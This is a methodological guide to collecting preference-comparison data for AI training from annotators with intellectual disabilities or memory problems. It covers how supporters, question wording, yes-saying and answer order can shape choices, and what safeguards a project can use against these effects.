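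Vulnerable annotators also have more reason to please a helper than most survey respondents do, because they may depend on that person for meals, money or company. Chang, Reig and colleagues (2025), in *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent*, interviewed older Americans about AI agents that might help them at home. One woman described a friend with memory problems whose son and lawyer had changed her will without consulting her. The friend was reluctant to find another lawyer because she feared her son would stop loving her. If her son were holding the tablet while she compared answers, she would have good reason not to choose one that explained how to challenge the new will.

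### Other people in the room

A husband, parent or care worker who only sits and listens can affect answers too. Survey organisations tell interviewers to work in private, but as Olson and colleagues point out, many interviews take place in front of people the respondent knows. Their presence can make respondents more guarded about sensitive subjects. Teenagers, for example, tend to report less drug use when a parent is in the room. A relative can also help by remembering things the respondent has forgotten.

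That benefit mostly doesn't apply to preference data, because there is usually no fact for a relative to supply. The better reason to let someone stay is that the annotator wants them there. An anxious young man, for example, may refuse to begin without his mother. She can then sit behind him, where he can't see her face and she can't see the screen. The supporter should record her presence.

### How questions change when helpers ask them

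Even experienced interviewers often change the wording of questions. Schäfers and Schachler (2022), in *Die Interviewführung in standardisierten Interviews mit Menschen mit kognitiven Beeinträchtigungen*, observed 12 interviews with residents of German homes for people with intellectual disabilities. The four interviewers worked for a large research institute and had spent a day training for the project. Of the 3,551 questions they should have asked, they read 60% exactly as written and changed another 15% slightly. They changed the meaning of 6%, left 4% unfinished and never asked 14%.

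Some of the changes that altered a question's meaning look harmless. One interviewer was supposed to ask about a person's general health but added "How do you feel?", which shifted the question to how the person felt that day. Another asked when a disability had begun and suggested an answer without waiting for one. Schäfers and Schachler followed each question through to the recorded answer, including any second attempt, and judged 22% of these sequences problematic.

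The interviewers differed considerably in how often they reworded questions. However, each interviewer kept the same observer throughout, so some of the difference could come from how strictly the observers judged them. Rewording is also common outside disability research. Schäfers and Schachler cite general population surveys in which interviewers departed from the script on up to 43% of questions.

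In quality-of-life interviews, interviewers' changes to the questions can make people's lives look better than they are. In the interviews examined in Antaki's *Interviewing persons with a learning disability* (1999), the official questionnaire was often barely recognisable. According to Schäfers and Schachler, on average only 13% of the questions were close to the script when first asked. Some changes made the language easier, but others lowered the standard for a good score. For example, an interviewer might ask whether anyone at the day centre was nice instead of whether the person had enough friends. Antaki thinks the interviewers were trying to be sensitive, but interviewees could get high scores on unambitious questions that nobody would ask a person without a disability.

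*Shaping clients' answers* (Antaki, Young and Finlay, 2002) found that care staff with no interview training did much the same. It analysed recordings of five interviews about the quality of a service, each with 42 questions. The staff repeated the trained interviewers' departures from neutrality and added some of their own. Overall, this arguably prompted "better" answers about a service that care staff provide. Both studies are good evidence of how helpers reshape answers, but their samples were small and neither measured how far the scores rose.

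In *Personalised revision of "failed" questions* (Antaki, 2002), interviewers sometimes treated a well-formed answer as unacceptable and revised the question to suit the person. Even when neither A nor B is the "better" answer, a supporter may think one is more sensible, and asking "Are you sure?" can have the same effect. Suppose annotators split evenly between A and B, and a supporter asks "Are you sure?" only after they choose B. If one in five of them then switches, A's share rises from 50% to 60%. If the supporter asks after every choice and one in five switches either way, the split stays even. A follow-up question is therefore much less likely to skew the results when the supporter asks it every time.

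Single words can also matter. When Chang and colleagues tested their materials, older adults with memory problems reacted badly to technology called "AI" or an "agent", but were more open to the same scenarios when the researchers said "bot". A supporter's casual choice between those words could affect which answer an annotator prefers in a comparison about how much a chatbot should do for someone.

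### Pursuing an answer until it comes

Antaki, Finlay and Walton (2007), in *Conversational shaping*, show in more detail how a helper can get a usable answer without getting a clear one. They studied about 30 hours of video from an English home for people with intellectual disabilities. In one exchange, a staff member called Dave goes round the table to find out who wants to go out the following evening.

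Dave reminds a resident, Alec, of a club that Alec already knows. Alec turns to a visiting researcher and talks about playing darts. Dave agrees about the darts and asks Alec whether he wants to go to a concert the next night. Alec asks where it is. Dave mentions music and sandwiches, says it is at the club where they play darts, and gives the club's name when Alec asks again. Alec goes back to telling the researcher about darts. Dave shortens the question, asking only whether Alec wants to go tomorrow night, but Alec keeps talking about darts. Dave repeats the word "darts" and asks the short question again, and Alec says yes.

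Each of Dave's moves is reasonable, but his final question no longer mentions the concert, and darts is the last thing he mentioned before asking it. Alec may have agreed to a concert or to a game of darts, or he may just have wanted the questions to stop. A form that recorded only "Alec: yes" would not show which. Antaki and colleagues add that people of equal status rarely repeat a question in exactly the same words. Teachers do it to pupils and lawyers to witnesses, and it implies that the first response was not good enough.

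People sometimes resist pressure. Another resident, Henry, had said he no longer wanted to go to a social club. Dave asked whether it was boring, told Henry people there would miss him, asked whether that made him happy or sad, and finally demanded a yes or no. Henry said no, and Dave accepted it. An answer can therefore be right even when the recording shows pressure, but a less determined annotator might have given in.

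These conversations were about household plans, and Antaki and colleagues chose them to show how such exchanges work, not how common they are. But Dave had a practical reason to press for an answer, because he needed to know who was coming. A supporter who must finish 20 comparisons before lunch has a similar reason to press.

### Reactions and records

Annotators can also learn from how a helper reacts. In *Brilliant, next question* (2000), Antaki, Houtkoop-Steenstra and Rapley studied why interviewers say "brilliant" or "excellent" after an answer, a habit that seemed more prominent in interviews with people with learning disabilities. They argue that the praise marks progress through the questionnaire and has little to do with what the person said, but an annotator may not realise this. If a supporter says "brilliant" after A and "okay" after B, perhaps only because B took longer, the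 annotator may start choosing A more often. A smile, a warmer reading voice or a glance at the favoured answer could have the same effect, and the supporter may not notice doing any of this.

Helpers can influence the data one last time when they record the choice. During the same round of planning, Dave asked a resident called Dominic whether he wanted to go to the club, and Dominic mimed playing a guitar. Dave said yes, put his thumb up and moved on. Dominic may well have meant yes, but he may have been asking whether there would be a band. Similarly, a supporter could record a preference for answer B because the annotator laughed at it, although people laugh at bad answers too. The record should describe what the annotator did separately from what the supporter thinks it meant.

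### What helpers want

A helper can care about an annotator and still want a different answer. Chang and colleagues interviewed 16 healthy older adults and nine pairs, each made up of an older adult with memory problems and the relative who cared for them. The interviewees saw storyboards in which an AI agent did things such as reporting dangerous driving or locking the front door when a man with memory problems tried to leave. The carers felt ultimately responsible and wanted control over the agent. Several, including a 20-year-old who supported his mother, wanted to make the final decisions themselves, although one thought that a sufficiently intelligent agent should take part. The older adults with memory problems wanted the agent to speak up for them when they no longer could, and one wanted to name it in her legal papers. They also worried that it might tell their children about their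 driving.

Nine pairs is a small sample, and only one of the older adults had a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. The researchers also interviewed each pair together, so the older adults discussed control in front of the people who might take it from them. Their private views could have been stronger or different.

The disagreement matters for preference data because developers may ask people to compare this kind of behaviour. Suppose the prompt is "I got lost driving home. Should I tell my daughter?" Answer A urges the man to tell her today, while Answer B goes through the risks and leaves the decision to him. His daughter may have excellent reasons to prefer A, so she should not help him with this comparison, though she could help him compare answers about recipes.

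Paid helpers have interests too. A care worker has a stake in answers about complaints, staffing and residents' rights. A helper whose pay depends on the number of comparisons completed gains from hurrying, and a developer's employee may hope that the newer model wins. Before assigning comparisons, a project can ask each helper which topics affect their job, money or family, and give those topics to someone else. This is easier than looking for helpers with no interests.

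### A familiar supporter or a stranger

A familiar supporter may know that a particular sound means "no", or that an annotator with aphasia often says "yes" when she means "no". In *Conversational shaping*, Dominic makes an unclear remark while peeling potatoes with Peter, a staff member. Peter suggests that Dominic is asking where Peter's glasses are, Dominic says yes, and both of them benefit from the guess.

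But Peter does not always understand him. Over lunch, Dominic uses gestures and a few words to describe a lady with glasses, apparently in response to another resident's joke. Peter makes several guesses, tells him to eat up, and eventually suggests that Dominic has had one of his funny dreams. Dominic agrees with that too. If an annotator tends to accept whatever a supporter proposes, the annotator's "yes, that's what I meant" is weak evidence that the supporter understood.

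A stranger has less power over the annotator's life and makes fewer assumptions about their tastes, but may miss small signals or make an anxious person more anxious. Rewording can still happen with a stranger, as it did with the professional interviewers in Germany. No study has compared familiar and unfamiliar supporters on preference data, so the choice depends on which risk is greater for the annotator and the topic.

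| Situation | Sensible choice |
|---|---|
| The annotator's signals are hard to read and the topic is neutral | A familiar supporter with training |
| The annotator speaks or points clearly and the topic involves their care or family | A trained stranger |
| The signals are hard to read and the topic is sensitive | A familiar supporter to help with understanding, and a stranger to record the choice |
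| The annotator needs only a reader | Software, with a supporter nearby for technical problems |

When a familiar supporter and a stranger share the work, the supporter first writes down how the annotator shows yes, no, tiredness and "I don't know". The supporter stays while the annotator listens to the answers, then moves out of sight before the annotator chooses. The stranger asks the question and uses the notes to interpret and record the response. This takes twice as many helpers, so a project might reserve it for comparisons where influence would do the most harm.

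### Fixed wording and room to explain

Survey organisations usually try to limit interviewers' influence by standardising how they conduct interviews. Under the rules Olson and colleagues summarise, interviewers read each question exactly as written, follow up an inadequate answer without suggesting another, acknowledge an adequate one, and record what the person said. Critics reply that this works badly when questions are difficult, because people who misunderstand them give consistent answers to the wrong question. Antaki, Young and Finlay describe a choice between a literal interview, which may be robotic and insensitive, and a tailored one, which may be invalid.

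Every annotator should hear the same question, the same reminder that there is no right answer, and the same follow-ups. But the pace, the number of breaks and the number of times the supporter reads an answer aloud can vary with the person. A project can write short explanations of hard words in advance and give them to all the supporters.

Explanations raise a problem that ordinary surveys don't have, because the difficult text may be part of what the annotator is judging. Suppose answer B uses the word "reimbursement" and answer A says "your money back". If the supporter explains "reimbursement", B loses its main disadvantage, and the data may no longer show that the annotator prefers plain language. Without the explanation, though, the annotator can't judge what B says. The project has to decide whether it wants the preference before the explanation, the one after it, or both. To get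 both, it can ask for a choice at each point and store the two separately. It should select the comparisons for this in advance and tell the annotator why it is asking twice, so that the second question doesn't sound like a correction.

### Answering in private

Some surveys let people hear the questions through headphones and tap their answers on a screen, so that nobody nearby learns the questions or the answers. People tend to report more drug use and other sensitive behaviour this way than when they answer an interviewer aloud. For preference data, the annotator could hear both responses, replay either one and press one of two large buttons to choose. The screen should then clear so that a helper can't see the choice and praise or question it.

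Privacy also has drawbacks. Some people dislike headphones or press buttons at random, and a supporter who can't hear the answers can't explain them. A synthetic voice may also shift preferences, as Broukhim and colleagues found, so a project that mixes recorded and live reading should note which one each annotator heard.

An annotator who can't use the buttons may still be able to say or show "one" or "two" to a helper who hasn't seen or heard the options. The software puts the answers in random order, and the helper enters only the number. A helper who always encourages "one" then favours neither answer overall, but the resulting errors still weaken the measured preference, as random proxy errors do.

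The helper may still work out which answer is which. If the first recording lasts ten seconds and the second lasts a minute, the helper can tell them apart by how long the annotator listens. The helper should therefore wait outside or face away until both recordings have finished, or the project should use this method only for answers of similar length. The annotator may also comment on an answer aloud, and the helper should note when that happens.

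### What supporters may and may not do

Supporters need rules for situations where they would otherwise improvise. The rules below assume that the supporter never touches or steadies the annotator's hand, because physical facilitation raises separate doubts about who is answering.

| Moment | The supporter may | The supporter may not |
|---|---|---|
| Starting | Explain that either answer is fine and that the annotator can stop | Mention what the developer hopes to find |
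| Reading | Read both answers in full, in the order shown, and repeat either on request | Summarise, skip or comment |
| A hard word | Give the prepared explanation and note it down | Make up an example that favours one answer |
| Waiting | Stay silent for ten seconds or longer, looking at neither answer | Lean towards an answer or watch the annotator's hand |
| No choice | Repeat the question once, then offer "neither", "I can't tell" or a break | Suggest an answer and wait for a nod |
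| An unclear choice | Ask "Was that the first or the second?" and record it as unclear if it stays unclear | Decide what the annotator must have meant |
| After the choice | Say "Thank you, here's the next one" every time | Praise, look surprised or ask "Are you sure?" |

Ten seconds is a starting point, and some annotators will need much longer. If an annotator asks "Which one do you like?", the supporter can say that they don't mind and that the project wants to know what the annotator thinks. Refusing to reply would feel rude and might worry the annotator.

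### Training with recorded practice

Telling supporters to be neutral is probably not enough. *Conversational shaping* describes a 1991 study in which Marková asked tutors to join a discussion on the same terms as participants with intellectual disabilities. The tutors were already involved in disability advocacy and wanted to cooperate, but they soon drifted back into teaching because the participants did not start topics themselves. Survey research offers little guidance on what works better, as Olson and colleagues found few studies that tested whether training improves how interviewers ask questions.

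Practice should at least include the situations that make supporters depart from the rules. A colleague can play an annotator who says nothing, laughs at one answer, picks the answer most people would find rude, or says "yes" when asked to choose between two. The supporter records the session, listens to it with a trainer, marks each departure from the rules and tries again. Schäfers and Schachler recommend training with real interview recordings, particularly for handling misunderstandings, though a project would need permission from the people recorded.

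One training day at the start will not prevent later drift, so the project should repeat the practice sessions during collection. Olson and colleagues review several studies in which interviewers sped up as they gained experience. Similarly, a supporter who read every answer carefully in the first week may be rushing by the sixth.

### Reviewing sessions

With the annotator's consent, the project should record every session and review a random sample, because supporters may act differently in sessions they know someone will check. Audio recordings don't capture pointing or glances, so video is better if the annotator accepts it and the camera can keep other residents out of the shot.

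Schäfers and Schachler's coding scheme provides a good basis for a checklist. They coded up to four steps for each question: how the interviewer first asked it, how the person responded, how the interviewer asked again, and how the person responded to that. A reviewer of preference data could answer these questions for each comparison:

- Did the supporter read both answers in full, and ask the question exactly, with a slight change or with a change of meaning?
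- Did the annotator choose clearly, choose before hearing both answers, show confusion, or refuse?
- What did the supporter say or do next, and did the annotator's choice change?
- Did the supporter or anyone else show a preference?
- Which answer did the annotator choose?

The reviewer should answer the last question without seeing the supporter's entry, so that a mismatch reveals a possible recording error. Each reviewer should also cover several supporters, because otherwise the project cannot tell a careless supporter from a strict reviewer.

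Suppose each of the 200 annotators in the hypothetical project makes 15 comparisons, so that each of the ten supporters handles 300. Reviewing 30 per supporter means checking 300 of the 3,000 comparisons. If a supporter leads the annotator in one comparison out of ten, their sample has about a 96% chance of including at least one instance. If it happens in one out of fifty, the chance is a little under half. A sample with no leading is therefore good evidence that the supporter doesn't lead annotators often, but they may still do so occasionally.

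Some signs of trouble can be found without listening to the sessions. Reading two 300-word answers aloud at 150 words a minute takes four minutes, so a supporter who finishes such comparisons in 90 seconds is not reading them in full. A supporter who never records "I can't tell" is also suspicious, as is an abrupt change in an annotator's preferences when a new supporter takes over. These checks won't catch everything. Olson and colleagues describe a study that tested statistical warnings based on interview lengths and suspicious answer patterns against three interviewers known to have falsified data, and the warnings worked in some respects and failed in others.

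In the recordings, reviewers should look for annotators who check the supporter's face before choosing, repeat the supporter's last word, or change their minds whenever they hear a follow-up question. One instance means little, but if the pattern continues, the supporter should stop collecting data until they have practised again, and someone else should repeat a few of the comparisons with the annotator, if the annotator is willing. The original answers should stay on file with the supporter's code number, the names or roles of anyone else present, and a note of each explanation and repeated question.

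## Writing comparisons that annotators can answer themselves

If a question is too hard for the annotator, even a supporter who follows every rule will shape the data, because someone has to do the part the annotator can't. *Testing ActiveYou II* (2021) reports a trial of a Norwegian questionnaire about activities with nine children with disabilities. The children with intellectual disabilities needed a parent or an interviewer to help them answer, especially when they had several options to choose from. Some of the nine could say how often they did something, with answers like "I do this every other Friday", but struggled to find the matching category. An adult who then picks the category is making a judgement that a better question would have left to the child.

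Open questions can leave people with nothing to say, even though they seem fairer because they don't suggest an answer. *Questioning the answer* (Pilnick, Clegg and colleagues, 2010) analysed recordings of eight meetings about young people with intellectual disabilities who were leaving school. At one meeting, a young man called Stephen had the chance to add anything to the agenda. He hesitated and said he couldn't think of anything. His parents had nothing to add either, and his father explained that he hadn't been sure what was going to happen. An annotator who is asked "What do you think of these two answers?" is in much the same position, and a kind supporter will soon start making suggestions.

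| Question | What the annotator has to do | What a helper may end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| "What do you think of these two answers?" | Find a basis for comparison and the words for it | Suggesting things to say |
| "How much better is A, from 1 to 5?" | Turn a preference into a number | Choosing the number |
| "Is A better?" | Say yes or no | Treating a polite yes as a choice |
| "Which is better, A or B?" | Remember both options | Repeating one of them |
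| "Show me the one you like better", with a card for each | Point | Interpreting an unclear gesture |

In early interview research with children and adults with intellectual disabilities, yes-or-no questions and choices among pictures got appropriate answers most often. Spoken either-or questions came next, ahead of spoken multiple-choice questions and open questions. But an appropriate answer can be false, and people can answer yes-or-no questions without understanding them.

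### Saying yes

In their 1981 study "When in doubt, say yes", Sigelman and colleagues asked people with intellectual disabilities pairs of contradictory questions, such as whether they were usually happy and whether they were usually sad. Many people said yes to both. The researchers concluded that acquiescence, the tendency to say yes or agree regardless of the question, made answers to yes-or-no questions suspect in this population. A person whose moods change a lot might honestly say yes to both questions, but the method catches contradictions that a single question would miss.

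Rapley and Antaki objected in 1996 that this literature blamed the people answering without publishing detailed transcripts of what the interviewers had said to them. Pilnick and colleagues describe one of Rapley's later examples, in which an interviewer needs a woman called Anne to answer "never", "sometimes" or "usually", but she says "no". The interviewer asks "never?" and then "sometimes?", and Anne sticks to her answer. She changes it to one of the three options only after the interviewer adds "or usually". She may have given in, or worked out that the form didn't accept "no".

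Hollomotz (2018), in *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability*, gives examples from interviews with 29 adults about risk, sex and social life. One man's support staff chose his clothes every morning. When the interviewer asked "Are you happy with that?", he said he was quite happy. The interviewer then asked if he would rather pick his own clothes, and he said he would. He may have been agreeing with everything, but Hollomotz points out that he may instead have missed the words "with that" and answered a question about whether he was happy. Finlay and Lyons (2001), in *Methodological issues in interviewing and using self-report questionnaires*, list modifiers like "with that" among the features of questions that cause trouble, along with generalisations and judgements of quantity. They argued in later work that people may also say yes when a question is too long or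 when they don't know the answer.

The same interviews contain firm refusals. One woman answered a loud "yeah" when asked whether couples could hold hands, spend time together, cuddle and kiss, and an equally loud "no" when asked whether they could have sex. Her first four answers alone would have looked like acquiescence.

The critics make a good case that interviewers cause some of the yes-saying, though a few transcripts can't show how much. An automatic yes is not evidence of a preference, whatever causes it. *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement* (2023) cites research in which more demanding questions were more likely to get biased responses. That supports rewriting hard questions before concluding that an annotator can't answer them.

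Suppose 120 of the 200 annotators in the hypothetical project prefer the short answer about the refund and 80 prefer the long one. Suppose also that 40 of the 200, split in the same proportion, say yes to every question. If supporters ask "Is the short answer better?", 136 people (68%) will say yes. If they ask "Is the long answer better?", 104 people (52%) will say yes, so each answer gets a majority from the same group. Asking "Which one do you like better?" avoids this problem because "yes" doesn't answer the question, but the problem returns if a supporter responds to a yes with "This one?"

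The question should also avoid negatives and conditions. Hollomotz's interviewer asked "Do you hate broccoli?" instead of "Do you not like broccoli?", which felt harsh but was harder to misunderstand. A question like "Which one would you like better if you were in a hurry?" adds a condition that the annotator may not hear.

### Choosing by position

Annotators can't answer a comparison by just saying yes, but they can still answer without judging it by picking the option in a particular position. In *Social Robots for People with Developmental Disabilities*, Wu and Bartram (2018) describe designing a screen for a small service robot and testing it with three women in a Canadian group home. They report that some residents would just choose "whatever comes the first" as the best option, so they planned to focus on people with stronger cognitive and verbal skills, and on caregivers. Two caregivers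 filled in the follow-up questionnaire, which also asked them to rate how interested the users had been.

Wu and Bartram make this remark without reporting how often anyone chose the first option or whether the choices changed when the order did. A later thesis on the same home, Wu's *Interaction Design for Socially Assistive Robots for People with Developmental Disabilities* (2019), also relied on interviews and focus groups with caregivers, and on observation and cognitive tests with residents. Only one of the three women in the 2018 study had very limited speech. Another talked readily even to strangers, but tended to give answers that would please the questioner. Showing the same options in a different order would have been an easy way to find out which residents could choose for themselves.

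Researchers have given more attention to the opposite habit, choosing the last option. *Outcome Measures in intellectual disability* (2024), a review of questionnaires, lists this recency bias among the common response biases of people with intellectual disabilities, and notes that some people can't hold a question in memory while deciding how to answer it. Hollomotz cites Finlay and Lyons's explanation that people who read well usually see the options in writing, whereas people who don't read have to remember a spoken list, and the last item is the easiest to remember. Keeping a card for each answer in view should reduce the problem by reminding the annotator that the answer exists, but they still have to remember what it contained.

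#### Reversed pairs

To separate position bias from preference, the project presents the same pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. An annotator who prefers the short answer will choose it both times, while an annotator who always takes the first option will choose the short answer once and the long answer once. A single repeat proves little, because someone who guesses will pick the same answer twice half the time. Ten repeated pairs are much more informative, as these invented results show:

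| Annotator | Same answer both times | First option both times | Last option both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farida | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| George | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Hana | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Ivo | 6 | 0 | 4 |

Someone guessing at random would average 5 in the first column and 2.5 in each of the others. They would score 9 or more in the first column only about 1% of the time, so Farida is almost certainly expressing preferences. George is choosing by position. Hana's results look like guesses, but she might also find both options equally good in most pairs. Ivo's results are the hardest to interpret, because a guesser would score 6 or more in the first column 38% of the time, but all four of his inconsistent pairs went to the last option. He may have real preferences on some topics and choose whatever he heard last when he has forgotten the rest. The project can decide later whether to train on George's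 answers, but it can already try shorter texts or pictures with him.

Reversal also helps to correct the total. Suppose 60 of the 200 annotators always choose the first option, and 60% of the other 140 prefer the short answer. When the short answer comes first, 144 people, or 72%, choose it. When it comes last, only 84 people, or 42%, do. The Bradley-Terry score gap is 0.94 in one order and −0.32 in the other, so the order alone decides which answer appears to win. The project can recover the missing figures from the two shares:

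share choosing by position = 72% − 42% = 30%

share preferring the short answer among the rest = 42% / (100% − 30%) = 60%

Averaging the two orders gives 57%, which is slightly too low because the 60 people who choose by position add equal numbers of votes to both sides.

Many projects randomise the order but show each pair to each person only once. That is enough for the correction above if everyone with a position bias favours the same position. But if 30 people always choose the first option and 30 always choose the last, the short answer gets 57% in both orders, so the bias doesn't appear in the totals and can be detected only by showing people the same pair more than once.

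The repeat should come later in the session or on another day, and the supporter should say at the start that some pairs will come up again. The project should also account for screen position. After a stroke, for example, some people don't notice things on one side, or can reach only one side comfortably. If the answer that comes first is always on the left, the project can't tell whether an annotator habitually chooses the first option or the left one. It can solve this by varying order and side separately, or by placing one card above the other.

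### Choosing between things

Behavioural researchers have long experience with people who can't answer questions in words. In a paired-stimulus preference assessment, the person repeatedly chooses between two objects or activities, and the researcher ranks them by how often the person picks each one. Fisher and colleagues published the best-known version in 1992. The main steps are:

1. **Find the candidates.** Ask the person and people who know them what they enjoy. *Making Preference Assessments More Acceptable and Effective for People with Dementia* (2026) used items that both the participant and a carer had named, such as books, puzzles and word searches.
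2. **Introduce each item.** Let the person see or try it. In *The Effects of Quality of Reinforcement on the Resurgence of Responding* (2025), the researcher showed participants how to use each one.
3. **Offer two items.** Put both within reach and say "Pick one". In Fisher's procedure, the item the person approached first counted as the choice.
4. **Give the person what they chose.** Take the other item away. The 2025 study allowed 20 seconds with the chosen item, during which the researcher didn't interact with the participant.
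5. **Go through all the pairs.** Fisher and colleagues paired each of 16 items once with every other item, which makes 120 choices.

The older procedure presented one item at a time, and people often approached nearly everything. Fisher and colleagues found that presenting items in pairs separated liked from less-liked items more clearly and better predicted which would work as rewards. *Assessing Preferences for Animals in Children with Autism* used videos instead of objects. In *A Comparison of Forced-Choice Preference Assessment Procedures*, a child chose the same items whether a parent or an unfamiliar therapist presented them. This is encouraging for anyone worried about helper effects, but the evidence comes from one child choosing between objects. These methods are less dependable for people with profound multiple disabilities, whose choices don't always identify things that work as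 rewards.

In a project comparing synthetic voices, five voices make ten pairs, or 20 presentations if each pair is played in both orders. The annotator hears a sentence in each voice, presses one of two buttons, and then hears a joke or the weather forecast in the chosen voice. This last step matters because it gives the choice a consequence. In most preference data collection, an annotator who picks an answer just gets another pair to compare.

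#### Talking Mats

Talking Mats, a tool from speech and language therapy, lets people give opinions by arranging pictures. The supporter lays out a mat with symbols along the top for "like", "not sure" and "don't like", then hands over one picture at a time and asks how the person feels about it. The person places each picture under a symbol. At the end the supporter goes over the whole mat with the person, moves any pictures the person wants moved and photographs the mat.

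*The effectiveness of Talking Mats with people with intellectual disability* (Murphy and Cameron, 2008) compared the mats with 48 people's usual ways of communicating. The mats produced more and better information, particularly from people with a reasonable understanding of language. In 2010, Murphy and colleagues reported similar benefits for 31 people with dementia. Murphy helped to develop the tool, so independent trials would be stronger evidence. The studies mainly assessed how well people communicated, and someone who communicates well one day may still give different answers on another. A project could check for this by repeating a few placements a week later.

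Annotators using a mat give their opinion of one thing at a time, so a mat suits general features of a chatbot, such as jokes, reminders or being told to see a doctor. Placing "jokes" under "like" doesn't mean that the annotator would prefer every answer with a joke in it. The project should keep these opinions as a separate kind of data, not convert them into choices between answers the annotator never saw.

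### From objects to long texts

An annotator who can choose between objects may still be unable to choose between texts. Someone choosing between tea and coffee can see both and knows how they taste. To choose between two 300-word answers about a tenancy, an annotator has to understand each one, remember the first while considering the second, decide what matters and weigh one against the other. *Outcome Measures in intellectual disability* reports that average literacy in forensic services for people with intellectual disabilities, most of whom have mild disabilities, is about that of a six- or seven-year-old.

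Many adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities cannot manage even short interview questions. *Responsiveness to self-report interview questions by adults with intellectual and developmental disability* analysed interviews with 11,391 American service users in 2008–2009, using questions that proxies were not allowed to answer. Interviewers judged that 62.1% of the adults had answered, understood the questions and responded consistently. The share would probably be lower for comparisons of long texts, though better support might raise it.

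A project can make the task harder in stages, starting with two voices, then moving to two pictures, two single sentences and finally two short paragraphs. At each stage, the annotator judges several pairs in both orders. The project stops at the longest format in which the annotator's choices are consistent and collects the rest of their data in that format. It's best to begin with topics from the annotator's own life, such as buses, meals or television, because an unfamiliar topic adds difficulty unrelated to length.

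#### Shortening the answers

Shortening answers makes them easier to compare, but it can also change what annotators are judging. If an editor cuts both refund answers to 40 words, B becomes less tiring to read but loses its useful list of exceptions. A preference for the shortened B is weak evidence about the original, and a reward model trained on the original text with the new label would learn a preference the annotator never expressed.

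The safest rule is to store and train on exactly what the annotator saw or heard. Projects can also have the AI system write short answers, so that nobody has to edit them afterwards. The data will then be accurate about short answers, but may be a poor guide to what the same people would want from long ones.

The project can estimate how much shortening affects choices by asking annotators who can manage both versions to judge both. Suppose they judge 100 original pairs, repeat them a week later, and judge the shortened versions a week after that. If 12 choices change between the two rounds of originals and 30 change with the shortened versions, shortening has probably changed about 18 of the choices. Without the repeat of the originals, the project would have attributed all 30 changes to shortening. The result may not hold for people who could never manage the originals.

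Someone who edits the questions is also a helper, and their choices affect everyone who answers. Hollomotz had a group of 15 self-advocates with intellectual disabilities check the wording and pictures in advance. They objected to complicated words, and three of them tried out the questionnaire. Nobody in the pilot answered "What do others like about you?", so Hollomotz dropped questions of that kind. In *Self-reported measures in health research for people with intellectual disabilities*, Vlot-van Anrooij, Tobi and colleagues (2018) went further and adapted their health questions together with co-researchers who had intellectual disabilities.

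#### Reading aloud and pictures

Reading aloud removes the need to read but makes the task rely more on memory. It helps to leave the text on the screen, highlight each sentence as the annotator hears it, and let them replay either answer. The software should log replays, because the answer an annotator heard last may not be the one scheduled second.

Pictures can help with memory too, but people often read more into them than the designer intended. Hollomotz used 36 picture cards. Some people barely noticed them, while one woman used them to point out what she liked and didn't like. Several people took a picture of a man opening an oven as a warning of danger. Wu and Bartram add that some residents who understood their symbols might dislike them so much that they wouldn't look at them.

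Each answer in a comparison needs a marker that is easy to point at and has no meaning of its own, such as a circle for one answer and a square for the other. If answer A has a picture of a smiling pharmacist next to it, annotators could choose it because of the picture instead of the words. The project should also swap the markers between answers, in case an annotator prefers one shape.

### Checking understanding

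A comprehension check is a question with a known answer. In *Supporting autistic adults with complex communication needs in making their voices heard* (2025), researchers asked 11 young autistic adults five such questions, including whether they had mobility problems and whether they had children, and compared their answers with their caregivers'. The young adults left about a third of the questions unanswered and agreed with their caregivers on 71% of the rest. If they guessed yes or no at random whenever they didn't understand a question, 71% agreement would mean that they understood only about 41% of the questions they answered.

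Agreement also varied by question, from 88% on mobility to 50% on having children, and only five of the 11 consistently agreed with their caregivers. Passing a check on one question is therefore weak evidence that an annotator will understand the next. A project should check understanding on real comparisons during the work as well as at the start.

For the question about drinking beer with tablets, the supporter could ask "Which one says to talk to the pharmacist?" and let the annotator point. That is better than "Does this one mention a pharmacist?", which an annotator who always says yes would get right. Someone who guesses has a 50% chance of getting one question right, but only about a 6% chance of getting four right. The correct answer should come first in half of the questions.

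Checks can also influence the choice. An annotator who has just heard a question about the pharmacist may decide that the pharmacist is the important part. Asking after the choice avoids this, but some people who understood the answer will have forgotten it by then. One compromise is to check after the choice on about a third of the comparisons, and to replay the answers once before counting a mistake as a failure to understand.

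#### "Neither" and "I don't know"

In one of Hollomotz's interviews, the interviewer told a man a story about someone called Frank and asked what Frank should do. The man said he didn't know. When the interviewer asked if Frank could go and listen to another man's music, he said yes. When the interviewer asked if Frank should not go, he said "Not go". Hollomotz left the man's answers to these stories out of the data, but "I don't know" was probably true and worth recording.

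An "I don't know" card lets annotators say so without having to resist a supporter. *Effect of Indoor Climbing on Occupational Self-Efficacy and Employability* (2022), a trial involving people with intellectual disabilities, showed and explained all the response cards at the start, and used only three: "yes", "somewhat" and "no". A comparison could use one card for each answer and others for "the same", "neither" and "I don't know". "The same" records a judgement that the annotator likes both answers equally, "neither" records a fault that an A-or-B form would hide, and "I don't know" may mean that the annotator needs a shorter text.

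If five cards are too many, the annotator can start with three, for A, B and "I don't know", and the supporter can add the others once these are familiar. Silence needs its own category, separate from "I don't know". When the questions turned to sex, one man in Hollomotz's study moved to the far corner of his seat, fidgeted and gave one-word replies. The interviewer took this as embarrassment and ended the interview. Recording "I don't know" would have misrepresented him, because he may have known the answers but not wanted to give them.

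### Practice without teaching a preference

Practice items show annotators how to respond, but they can also teach them what to prefer. The clearest evidence comes from the driving game that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested with adults recruited without regard to disability. A vehicle loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. Participants learned these rules and then chose between two short stretches of driving. For example, a vehicle that collects two coins in three moves has lost one point, while a vehicle that drives three moves straight towards the goal has lost three points but is closer to the 50. Which stretch is better depends on whether the participant counts the points so far or judges how good the driving was.

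One group of 39 people saw the points so far for each stretch, another 43 saw how far the driving fell short of the best possible, and 42 saw neither figure. Both groups that saw a figure shifted their choices towards it, although nobody told them to use it. In a second experiment, with ten people in each group, participants learned to calculate one of the two measures and practised choosing by it, with feedback. Their choices moved towards the measure they had learned. Rewording the question had less consistent effects.

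When participants trained on one game and then played another, only the simpler habit of counting points carried over. Those who had learned the harder measure reported more trouble concentrating and applying it, and the researchers suspect these participants were tired.

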